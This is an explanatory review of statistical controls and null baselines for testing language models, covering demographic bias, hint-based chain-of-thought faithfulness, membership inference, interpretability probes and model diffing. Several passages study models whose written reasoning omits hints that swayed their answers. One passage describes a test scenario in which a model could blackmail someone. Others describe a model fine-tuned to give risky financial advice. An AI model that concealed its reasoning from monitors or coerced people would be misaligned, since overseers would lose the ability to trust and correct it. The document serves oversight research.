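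### Where bias survives, and where the test may miss it

Gender bias in classifying biographies appeared with both controls. Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models to name the person's profession in each of 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias-in-Bios collection. Changing the person in a biography to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger one compared with a matched paraphrase, and by 0.57 and 0.49 compared with a fixed sentence.

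This barely showed in the flip rate, because the gender swap flipped only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrases. The models usually gave one profession such a high probability that a shift of half a unit couldn't change the answer. If a model gave "professor" a probability of 50 percent, the same shift would lower it to 38 percent. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the difference in flip rate was no longer significant for the smaller model, but the signed shift was still clear.

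The signed result hardly depends on the control because the researchers swapped gender in both directions. Suppose that changing a man into a woman shifts the log-odds by s, the reverse change shifts them by −s, and the control edit always shifts them by c. The two differences are then s − c and −s − c. Multiplying each by its direction and averaging gives

½[(s − c) − (−s − c)] = s

so the control edit's own steady shift cancels. It doesn't cancel if the tester makes the change in only one direction.

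The choice of control edit changed a result in the reanalysis of Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about whether to treat a patient's pain. The original study had found that an old language model, GPT-2 Large, refused treatment to Asian men more often than to other groups. In the new regression, the researchers changed the patient's race only from White to another group. Changing White men to Asian men lowered GPT-2's log-odds of treatment by 0.087 when the control was a fixed sentence, a highly significant shift. The shift was only 0.004 when the control was a matched paraphrase, and could easily be chance. None of the other comparisons, which included two newer models and Black patients, was significant with either control.

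Yang and colleagues also repeated the original 28 comparisons between groups of patients. Five were significant, and for four of those, paraphrasing one group's description also had a significant effect. They take this as a reason to doubt that race caused the differences. This argument is weaker than it looks, because two effects can both differ from zero while one is much larger than the other. A paraphrase that makes GPT-2 more willing to treat everyone also does not explain why it treated Asian men worse than Hispanic men. The regression is better evidence because it compares the two effects directly.

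The direction of an effect may also matter in their last reanalysis. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) had found both positive and negative discrimination in Claude 2.0, using hypothetical decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Yang and colleagues gave 70 of these decisions to the two Llama models and changed the person from a 60-year-old white man in 14 ways. In the larger model, making the person Black raised the log-odds of a favorable answer by 1.00 on average, and making him 100 years old lowered them by 0.72. None of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase.

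But these tests compared only the amount of change. As with the four biographies, they would miss a steady push toward "yes" if paraphrases moved the answers just as far in both directions. The researchers say that their regression fits this set less well because every person is compared with a single reference. A paired test of the signed shifts is still possible and could give a different result. Demographic changes moved these models' answers no further than rewording did, but it is still unclear whether they moved them more consistently.

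Arcuschin and colleagues test whether a factor shifts decisions in a consistent direction. For each application they write one version that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or removes it, then look only at the applications where the model's decisions differ. If the model is just unstable, each version should be favored in about half of these. A split of 65 to 35 among 100 such applications would be hard to explain by chance. Across the three tasks, all 22 of the gender effects they found favored women, and all 21 of the effects of race or ethnicity favored minorities. These effects are not independent, since many come from the same models and similar edits, but instability alone would not produce such a pattern. The test doesn't solve the problem of compound edits, because if women's names lead the model to assume something else about an applicant, that assumption will also shift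 decisions in a consistent direction.

### What a failure to beat the control can mean

Some edits may flip no more answers than a paraphrase does because the paraphrase itself changed the meaning. In a medical description, a small change of wording can alter how severe a symptom sounds or how reliable the patient seems, and a good doctor might answer differently as a result. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording is guaranteed to preserve the meaning. If some paraphrases deserve a different answer, the control flips more answers than it should and the test becomes too strict. People could check a sample of the paraphrases to estimate how often this happens.

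Small samples are a bigger problem for the triage results. Suppose that for 10 of the 100 patients, either the gender swap or the paraphrase flips the answer, but not both. To be significant in a simple sign test at the researchers' threshold of 0.004, all 10 flips would have to come from the gender swap. JSD is more sensitive than the sign test, but a moderate gender effect could still have gone undetected.

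Even with 919 medical exam questions, the test could have missed an effect of gender on the smaller model. The reported p-value for that model, 0.272, implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points on its excess of 0.8 points, so a true excess of 3 points would still fit the data. The data also can't establish that the larger model is more sensitive to gender than the smaller one. Only the larger model's result was significant, but the two excesses, 1.4 and 0.8 points, are too close to tell apart with these data.

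A gender effect can matter even if it is no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. If changing a patient's gender changes 15 percent of diagnoses, that is a problem for those patients. The paraphrase control is right for deciding whether a model is especially sensitive to gender, and so whether a remedy aimed at gender would help. If the gender swap and the paraphrase flip equally many answers in no consistent direction, the problem is more likely to be general instability, and the developer should work on that instead. A report should give both flip rates, because the difference between them is zero both for a model that flips 2 percent of its answers after either edit and for one that flips 40 percent.

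### Hints and stated reasoning

Tests of whether a model's written reasoning is honest depend on the same kind of control. The tester adds a hint to a question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model's answer changes to B but its reasoning never mentions the professor, the tester counts the reasoning as unfaithful. This assumes the hint caused the change.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind, and all the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. For the five kinds that added text to the question, the answer changed to the hinted one in 10,276 of 29,880 runs. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of these changed answers, depending on the model. The study had no control edit, so some of the 10,276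 changes may be ordinary flips that happened to land on the hinted answer. These figures exclude the sixth "hint", which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, an edit other testers might use as a control.

Some answer switches would follow any edit to the prompt, and counting them makes a model's reasoning look less honest than it is. Suppose that adding a hint to 100 questions leads to 30 switches to the hinted answer, and that the reasoning mentions the hint in 18 of those 30, an admission rate of 60 percent. If adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead leads to 6 switches to the same answers, then about 6 of the 30 switches had nothing to do with the hint's content, and not mentioning the hint in those cases isn't dishonest. If none of those 6 mentions the hint, the admission rate among the other 24 is 18/24, or 75 percent.

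*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) makes a correction of this kind. It divides the admission rate by the share of hinted successes that are due to the hint, and caps the result at 1. In the example, this gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. But it compares against the question without a hint, so the correction removes only the answers the model would have given anyway. Switches that any added sentence would have caused still count as effects of the hint.

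Other studies also use the unhinted question as their control, but they vary widely in how many runs they sample. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares one run with the hint and one without. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) takes four or eight runs of each and reports results only for sets of questions where the total effect of the hint exceeds 5 percent. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran every question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and kept the 40 questions where the hint raised the frequency of the hinted answer by over 10 percentage points. This removes most of the noise, but if the model already gave the hinted answer half the time without the hint, roughly 7 percent of questions the hint didn't affect would still meet the threshold by chance. Far fewer would if the model rarely gave that answer.

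Open-ended questions reduce the problem, because an answer that changes at random is unlikely to match the hint exactly. On a multiple-choice question with four options, about a third of random switches away from the right answer will land on the hinted wrong one. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used open-ended puzzles.

Ordinary flips can also distort comparisons between models. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) looked only at questions where the answer changed when a hint was added. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of them, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3 percent. Noise probably doesn't explain all of a gap this large. But a model that often changes its answers for no reason will have more accidental switches in its sample, so it will seem less honest than a steadier model that treats hints the same way.

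Deciding whether the reasoning mentions the hint introduces another source of error. Young got an overall admission rate of 69.7 percent with one automatic classifier and 82.6 percent with another, from the same 10,276 cases. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, checked their classifier against human labels. It agreed with the labels 80 percent of the time, but only 36 percent of the admissions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. A classifier can easily reach high agreement when the reasoning in most cases doesn't mention the hint.

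Zaman and Srivastava's main objection is that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be part of how the hint changed the answer. They took reasoning that a model wrote after seeing a hint it never mentioned, and gave it to the same model with the hint removed from the question. The model was more likely to give the hinted answer than when it was given reasoning written without a hint. Macar and colleagues ran a similar test one sentence at a time and found that the effect usually built up gradually. The hint had influenced many small steps, such as which facts the model recalled and whether it reconsidered. This reasoning is incomplete, but a reader could still see the steps that led to the answer.

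Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each hinted question 128 times and estimated the chance of at least one admission in a given number of attempts. For one model and the professor's hint, the chance was close to 90 percent with 16 attempts. They argue that much of the apparent dishonesty is incompleteness, since the model does mention the hint given enough attempts. But the chance of at least one admission always rises with the number of attempts. A model that admitted the hint at random in 10 percent of runs would reach 81 percent in 16 attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁶), and a classifier that wrongly reported an admission in 5 percent of runs would reach 56 percent without any real ones. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the chance barely rose for two subtler kinds of hint. This is good evidence against a uniform rate of false alarms, but it doesn't show that the model used the hint in the runs where it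 didn't mention it.

Experiments that alter the model's reasoning also need control edits. Testers often delete steps or insert mistakes, and conclude that the reasoning matters if the answer changes. Yu and colleagues point out that these edits also change the information available to the model, so the researchers instead shuffle the steps and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. But the model may react to how unusual the shuffled text is. In a scenario where a model could blackmail someone, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into its reasoning that should discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A tester who used only the handwritten sentences could have concluded that the model's reasoning hardly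 affected its decision.

A tester can easily make an almost perfect control edit for a hint by changing which answer it names. "A professor thinks the answer is (C)" differs by one letter from the same sentence about B, so the tester can measure how much more often the model answers C when the hint names C than when it names B. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) comes close to this design in its test of closed models on medical questions, where some hints point to the right answer and others to a wrong one, but it compares both with the question without a hint. Comparing the two hinted versions with each other would cancel the effect of having any hint at all.

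## Comparing with a system that lacks the property

Many tests produce a score, such as how often a tester can tell which texts a model was trained on. A null system shows how high that score could be without the claimed structure. In the ruler videos, for example, a system could score one third without looking at the ruler.

The null system can be a guesser that never queries the model, a predictor that uses only surface features, such as which words a text contains, or an untrained network with the same architecture as the real one but random weights. If the claim is that a tool helps people understand a model, the right comparison is an investigator who does the same job without the tool.

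### Guessing without the model

A membership test is meant to detect whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Copyright holders could use one as evidence, and researchers use them to check whether benchmark questions leaked into training. To find out how well the test works, researchers need texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers assemble the two groups themselves, often using older texts for the first and newer texts for the second.

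Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built guessers that never query any model and tried them on eight published datasets. Three are scored by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random outside text, so random guessing gets 50 percent. The other five are scored by the share of training texts that a test catches while wrongly flagging 1 or 5 percent of the outside texts, so random guessing gets the same 1 or 5 percent.

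| Dataset | Score | Best published test | Blind guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Caught at 1% false alarms | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5 | 2.7 |
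| LAION-MI (image captions) | Caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Caught at 1% false alarms | 18.8 | 55.1 |

In WikiMIA, the training texts are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the outside texts date from 2023 or later. A rule that finds the latest date in each text and checks whether it falls before 2023 identifies 52.3 percent of the training texts, more than the best published test does. The guesser in the table uses only which words appear in a text.

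Some of the other datasets had safeguards against this problem, but their two groups still differed. The Gutenberg books in both groups were first published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg had added them to its website at different times, between which it changed a link in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". Even without the formatting, a blind guesser identified 16.6 percent of the training books. For LAION-MI, researchers had machine-translated the outside captions into English, so those captions lacked some of the odd characters that people leave in text. The arXiv papers were only one month apart, but those from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a file name used for a conference deadline that month.

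Three of the guessers' wins are by less than a point and could be due to chance. Two of the datasets were also not public, so Das and colleagues had to build similar ones. But even if a blind guesser only ties with a published test, that test could have reached its score from dates and word choice alone, so the score is no evidence that the test detects training data. Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers split the data at random before training, because a blind guesser can then do no better than chance.

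### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on how AI systems work internally has a similar problem. They collect earlier findings that several standard methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Most of these methods read a network's internal activity, so they are not black-box tests, but a network with random weights can serve as a baseline for black-box tests too.

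Their example uses BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. It did better than chance. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with praise.

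As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues propose a significance test against random networks. The tester runs the whole analysis on the trained network and records its score. They then make B copies of the network with new random weights, run the same analysis on each, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks seldom do as well. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen threshold.

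In a test with 20 random copies of BERT and 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. The later layers showed a growing advantage over the copies. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

With only 20 random copies, this test can miss a real advantage. The smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if it beats all 20. If even one copy does as well by chance, p rises to 0.095. Correcting for the 12 layers tested, a precaution missing from the salmon study, would require at least 239 random copies before any layer could pass. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that the trained layers have no advantage.

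*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only some of them active at a time. Researchers often judge these features by how well a language model can describe what activates them. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't show that the features matter to the network's computation, and they recommend routine comparisons with random networks.

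### Investigators with and without tools

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help an investigator predict what the model will do. Its null system was an investigator without tools.

They started from surprising behavior in ordinary conversations. In one, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the range is really 2 to 11, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

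The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it had changed the rate by 15 or less. The false claims were plausible, because each came from an edit the investigator had thought worth trying.

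Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each of 1,294 claims about Gemma was true. In one condition it saw only the transcript of the conversation. In the others it could also call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, which answers questions about internal activity; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes that activity in words; or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other predictors. The table gives the AUC for each, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

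| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the three tools improved any predictor over the transcript alone, and two made Gemini clearly worse. More tool calls didn't help, nor did letting Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts. Without the transcript-only column, a score of 0.81 would look like a success for all three tools.

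The tools did affect the predictors' verdicts. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, mostly toward "this edit will have no effect". Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on the true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on the false ones. In one case, Gemma had looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user never mentioned, because it had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly decided that the default setting didn't matter. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

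The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. An investigator can often solve those cases by looking for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. In the new study, the causes were in the prompt. The behaviors were also fairly simple, and a tester with access to the model could run the edited prompt. Anthropic mostly uses these tools on questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues say their results neither support nor rule out that use. They also point out that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, don't compare the tools with reading the transcript.

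Results from Karvonen and colleagues cast some doubt on a common defense of such tools, that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. The researchers took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had pointed to a cause, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from only a description of the behavior. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In every case, each model included the published cause in its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models, but the result still suggests that these four causes were not hard to think of.

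The study also tested whether models have inside knowledge of themselves. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behavior, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. Llama cannot have inside knowledge of Qwen, yet it predicted Qwen's behavior equally well. The result was the same when the two models swapped roles.

### What ten answers reveal

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, built this kind of control into a benchmark. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, each by its own hidden rule. Every question listed ten facts, and the rule used between one and four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation.

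GPT-5.1 saw ten questions with a model's answers and wrote down the rule it thought the model was following. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's other answers. For the models without explanations, these predictions were right 75.0 percent of the time, while always choosing the more common answer was right about 48 percent of the time. A tool that reached 75 percent would therefore look impressive against the second baseline, even though it added nothing to what could be learned from the ten answers alone.

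Most of the tools were in this position. When GPT-5.1 also got the output of a sparse autoencoder or one of several other tools, accuracy was between 73.3 and 74.9 percent. Only gradient-based tools did better. The simpler one reached 77.9 percent, and the best, RelP, reached 79.7 percent.

The researchers also asked the models for their reasons, starting each reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model finish the sentence. This gave 81.8 percent for truthful models, more than any tool, and 73.1 percent for models with false explanations, slightly less than the ten answers alone. A study that never asks the model for its reasons may therefore credit a tool with information that researchers could have got by asking.

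The gradient tools look less useful when compared with the benchmark's stronger null system, a program that finds decision rules consistent with the ten answers and takes a vote among them, without looking inside the model. It scored 77.1 percent for the models without explanations, which cuts the simpler gradient tool's lead from 2.9 points to 0.8. For the models with false explanations, it beat that tool by 78.5 to 77.6 percent and nearly matched RelP. The program has an advantage because it assumes the kind of rule that the researchers planted. RelP was still much better at identifying which facts a rule used, scoring 78.4 against the program's 68.0 for the models without explanations.

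### Subtracting a baseline and conditioning on it

These comparisons don't show whether the program and the gradient tool found the same information. If they found different things, an investigator with both would do better than with either alone. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of comparing a signal with a baseline. Let R be the signal under test, such as a tool's output, let B be the baseline information, and let Perf(X) be the score of a predictor trained on X.

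Subtracting: Perf(R) − Perf(B)

Conditioning: Perf(B and R) − Perf(B)

The first formula, subtracting, measures how much better the signal performs than the baseline when each is used alone. The second, conditioning, measures how much the signal improves performance when added to the baseline. The conditioning result minus the subtracting result is always Perf(B and R) − Perf(R), which is how much the baseline adds to the signal. The two methods therefore give different results whenever the baseline contains something useful that the signal lacks.

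Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives an example with parts of speech. In a sentence that uses "record" once as a noun and once as a verb, a predictor that sees each word in isolation gets 75 percent right, because it has to give both uses of "record" the same label. A second predictor sees only a signal that carries information about words not playing their usual role, and it gets 25 percent right. Subtracting the first score from the second gives −50 points, which makes the signal look worthless. A predictor that sees both the word and the signal gets everything right, so conditioning on the word gives the signal +25 points.

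The choice between subtracting the baseline and conditioning on it changed a finding about real networks. Under subtraction, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. When the test conditioned on the words themselves, the part-of-speech information that the words don't supply lasted into much deeper layers. In ELMo, an older model, conditioning halved the gap between the two layers, from 0.04 bits to 0.02. For names and sentiment, both methods gave the same pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

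The difference is clearest when neither of two signals helps predict the answer alone, but together they determine it. Suppose B and R are independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the answer Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

| B | R | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only B still faces even odds on Y, and so does someone who sees only R. Each signal therefore carries 0 bits of information about Y, and subtracting gives 0 − 0 = 0 bits. Once someone knows B, learning R removes all the remaining uncertainty. With H for uncertainty in bits, conditioning gives

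H(Y given B) − H(Y given B and R) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Conditioning reveals this bit only if the predictor can combine the signals correctly. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes, which add up weighted inputs and cannot represent exclusive-or. Such a probe would measure 0 bits here even with conditioning.

Membership tests have a milder version of this problem. Some adjust for how hard a text is to predict. If developers split the data at random, a text's difficulty is unrelated to whether it was in the training data, but it helps a tester interpret how well the model predicts the text. Das and colleagues' comparison of the published tests with blind guessers is also a subtraction. It shows that the published scores are not evidence of detection, but a test could score below a blind guesser and still extract information from the model. A tester could check by giving the guesser the test's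 output and seeing whether the guesser's score improves.

The two studies of tools condition on the baseline by design, because the investigators with tools also had the transcript or the ten answers. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, checked a subset of 952 claims for supporting clues in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions. They found at least one such clue for 47 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones, and the clues alone predicted which claims were true with an AUC of 0.60. The transcript alone gave an AUC of 0.77, and adding the clues raised that by 0.001, so almost all the information in the clues was already in the transcript.

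Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2). Here I is the information, in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats), that the tool's output adds about a model's answer for someone who already has the question, the earlier answers and any explanation. In the exclusive-or case, the limit is 59 percentage points and the actual gain is 50, from 50% to 100%. If I is zero, no investigator, however skilled, can gain anything from the tool.

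### How strong a null system should be

If a null system is too weak, almost anything looks like structure. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) used probes to look for quantities from physics equations in the activity of small networks trained to solve those equations. One possible null shuffles a quantity's values across points in space and time. But the quantities and the activity of any such network both vary smoothly, and shuffling destroys the quantity's smoothness. Every quantity they tried passed this test easily.

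The researchers compared each network with five untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. In a network trained on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, a probe could account for 66 percent of the variation in one term of the equation. The figure was below 8 percent for 95 percent of the comparison networks. Since those networks were also smooth and had the same architecture, the difference is much better evidence than the 66 percent alone that training on the equation produced the structure.

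Shuffling can also be the stricter choice. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether particular directions in a model's internal activity carry the effect of a cue in the prompt. One of its null systems is a random direction with typical statistics. The other repeats the entire fitting procedure with shuffled answer labels, so it also captures any effect that the fitting itself produces. Only the second distinguished real effects from artifacts. In both studies, the better null system had more in common with the real system, apart from the property being tested, just as a good paraphrase control changes as much text as the edit it is compared with.

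An untrained network can be too strong a null system, because its architecture already gives it some structure. A random BERT preserves information about which words a review contains, and those words reveal whether the review is positive. The random network therefore isn't a null system for the claim that a layer contains information about sentiment, because it has that property too. It is a fair comparison for the claim that training put the information there, but even then, equal probe accuracy doesn't show that training added nothing. The trained network might represent sentiment in a more useful form, or use it in its answers, without making a simple probe any more accurate.

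Testers can get a more specific answer by randomizing only part of a network. In a test on place names, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word vectors of a small language model, Pythia-160m, and randomized the layers above them. Probes could recover some information about latitude and longitude from the word vectors alone. But they did significantly better on the trained model's final layers than on the randomized ones, so the word vectors can't account for all the geographic information the probes found in the trained layers.

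## Choosing the model or population to compare with

An untrained network can help show that a model has learned something, but not whether the model is unusual among trained models. For that, a tester needs a reference model or people who do the same task.

### Finding differences in paired answers

Suppose a company updates its chatbot and an outside tester wants to know what changed. A benchmark detects only the kinds of change its designers thought to measure. The tester can instead send the same prompts to both versions and search the answers for differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues automated this search in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). They collected two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and chatbots.

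A language model lists the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt. Software then groups similar differences, ignoring which model each one was about, and a language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives short, concise answers". The hypothesis applies to the model that most of the differences in the group were about. If fewer than 65 percent were about the same model, the researchers drop the group.

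Some patterns in a set of prompts are accidents, so the researchers test each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A judge, also a language model, sees both answers in random order without knowing which model wrote which. It picks the answer that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. This gives two measures:

frequency = prompts where the judge picks an answer / all prompts

accuracy = picks that match the hypothesis / all picks

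### Why shared traits disappear

Suppose a base model adds caveats to 10 percent of its answers, and two models that a company tuned from it each add them to 60 percent. Assume each model adds caveats at random, and the judge picks an answer only when the other has no caveat.

| Comparison | Only the first model adds a caveat | Only the second does | Frequency | Accuracy of "the first adds more caveats" |
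|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either tuned model with the base model | 54% | 4% | 58% | 93% |
| One tuned model with the other | 24% | 24% | 48% | 50% |

The caveats stand out when the tuned models are compared with the base model, but accuracy is no better than chance when the two tuned models are compared with each other. A tester who had only the tuned models would report no difference in caveats, although both add them to most answers.

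The same thing happens with any number of models. Write model i's rate as rᵢ = s + dᵢ, where s is the part that all the models share. Then

rᵢ − rⱼ = (s + dᵢ) − (s + dⱼ) = dᵢ − dⱼ

and s cancels. Fifty equally flattering chatbots allow 1,225 pairwise comparisons, none of which would reveal the flattery. The differences don't determine the rates either, since rates of 10, 60 and 60 percent have the same differences as rates of 40, 90 and 90. Measuring one model's rate directly would fix all the others, but the tester would have to know what to count, and often the point of the comparison is to find that out.

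Testers can reduce this problem by choosing a less closely related reference model. Most work comparing models' internal activity has paired a base model with its fine-tuned version, but Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared unrelated models. Their method reads internal activity, so it is not a black-box test, but it also requires choosing a reference model. When they compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1, they found a feature in Qwen that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives. They found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen when they compared it with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Comparing the Qwen and DeepSeek models with each other could easily have missed this feature, because both have it.

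A distant reference also makes differences harder to explain. Qwen and Llama differ in their training data, design and developer, so a tester can't tell which of these caused a difference in behavior. The base model is still the better reference for finding out what fine-tuning did to a model.

### Summaries and sparse autoencoders

Kempf and colleagues compared their summaries with a method that uses a sparse autoencoder. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads all the prompts and answers, and the autoencoder features that are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's become hypotheses. The method uses only Llama's internal activity, so the two compared models can remain black boxes.

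The researchers tried both methods on three pairs of models. Two pairs compared a model with a fine-tuned version of it: a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, and a Gemma model trained to assume its user is a woman. The third pair was two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Accuracy and frequency were similar for the two methods, and language models rated their findings about equally interesting.

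The summaries described behavior at a higher level than the autoencoder method did. For the newer Gemini release, the summaries mentioned tables that organize information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which chatbots use to draw tables. A direct count confirmed the change, with tables in 13.9 percent of the newer release's answers and 0.7 percent of the older one's.

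The way a tester ranks the findings can bury an important one. Both methods detected the fine-tuned Qwen model's harmful advice. The summary-based hypothesis about it had an accuracy of 100 percent but a frequency of only 3.4 percent, or 17 of the 500 prompts. A hypothesis that the same model gave shorter answers had an accuracy of 94.2 percent and a frequency of 82.6 percent. Earlier work ranked hypotheses by a single score similar to

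frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

which is the share of prompts where the hypothesis picks the right model minus the share where it picks the wrong one. The score is 0.73 for the short answers and 0.034 for the harmful advice, so the less serious finding would rank far higher.

### One model in three comparisons

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared two models on existing text rather than on text they generated. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to every word in about 80 million words of text, including web pages, books and code. A sparse autoencoder grouped words that appeared in similar contexts and had similar probabilities. The researchers kept a group if the median gap between the two models' probabilities was above 0.1, or if one model's probability was typically more than 2.7 times the other's. A language model labeled the groups, and the researchers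 corrected or discarded bad labels.

Their results include three comparisons of the same model, Llama 2 7B, and each gives a different picture of it.

| Reference model | Llama 2 7B is better at predicting | Llama 2 7B is worse at predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, a larger version | Tabs in narrative text | Book titles, bibliographic entries, nonstandard spellings |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, a version tuned for conversation | Source attributions, archival formatting | Conversational phrases, narrative style, web markup |
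| OLMo 2 7B, from another developer | Quotation marks, sequences of tabs | Semicolons, commas, other kinds of spacing |

Llama 2 7B looks good at the formatting of sources and archives when compared with the chat version, but weak on similar material when compared with the larger version.

An overall score would hide most of these differences. Perplexity, a standard measure, is lower when a model predicts text better. Llama and OLMo models of the same size differed by less than 0.1 in perplexity, yet comparing them produced the most groups. The chat version had a higher perplexity than Llama 2 7B (13.9 versus 9.9), but it predicted text better in 17 of the 26 groups that distinguished the two.

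A model that predicts a string better than another model does won't necessarily write it more often. To check, Tjuatja and Neubig had the 13-billion-parameter Llama and OLMo models write 500 texts each and counted eight strings, such as tabs and commas. Six were significantly more common in the texts of the model expected to write them more often. Only three of these, tabs, commas and "https", would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests, so the evidence for the other five strings is weak.

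### The prompts are a second reference choice

Kempf and colleagues tried two methods, and neither revealed that the fine-tuned Gemma model assumed its user was a woman. They found that few of the WildChat prompts were suited to bringing out the assumption, and that it appeared rarely and inconsistently even in responses to those few. A tester who already suspected something about gender could have written better prompts, but then the search would no longer be open-ended.

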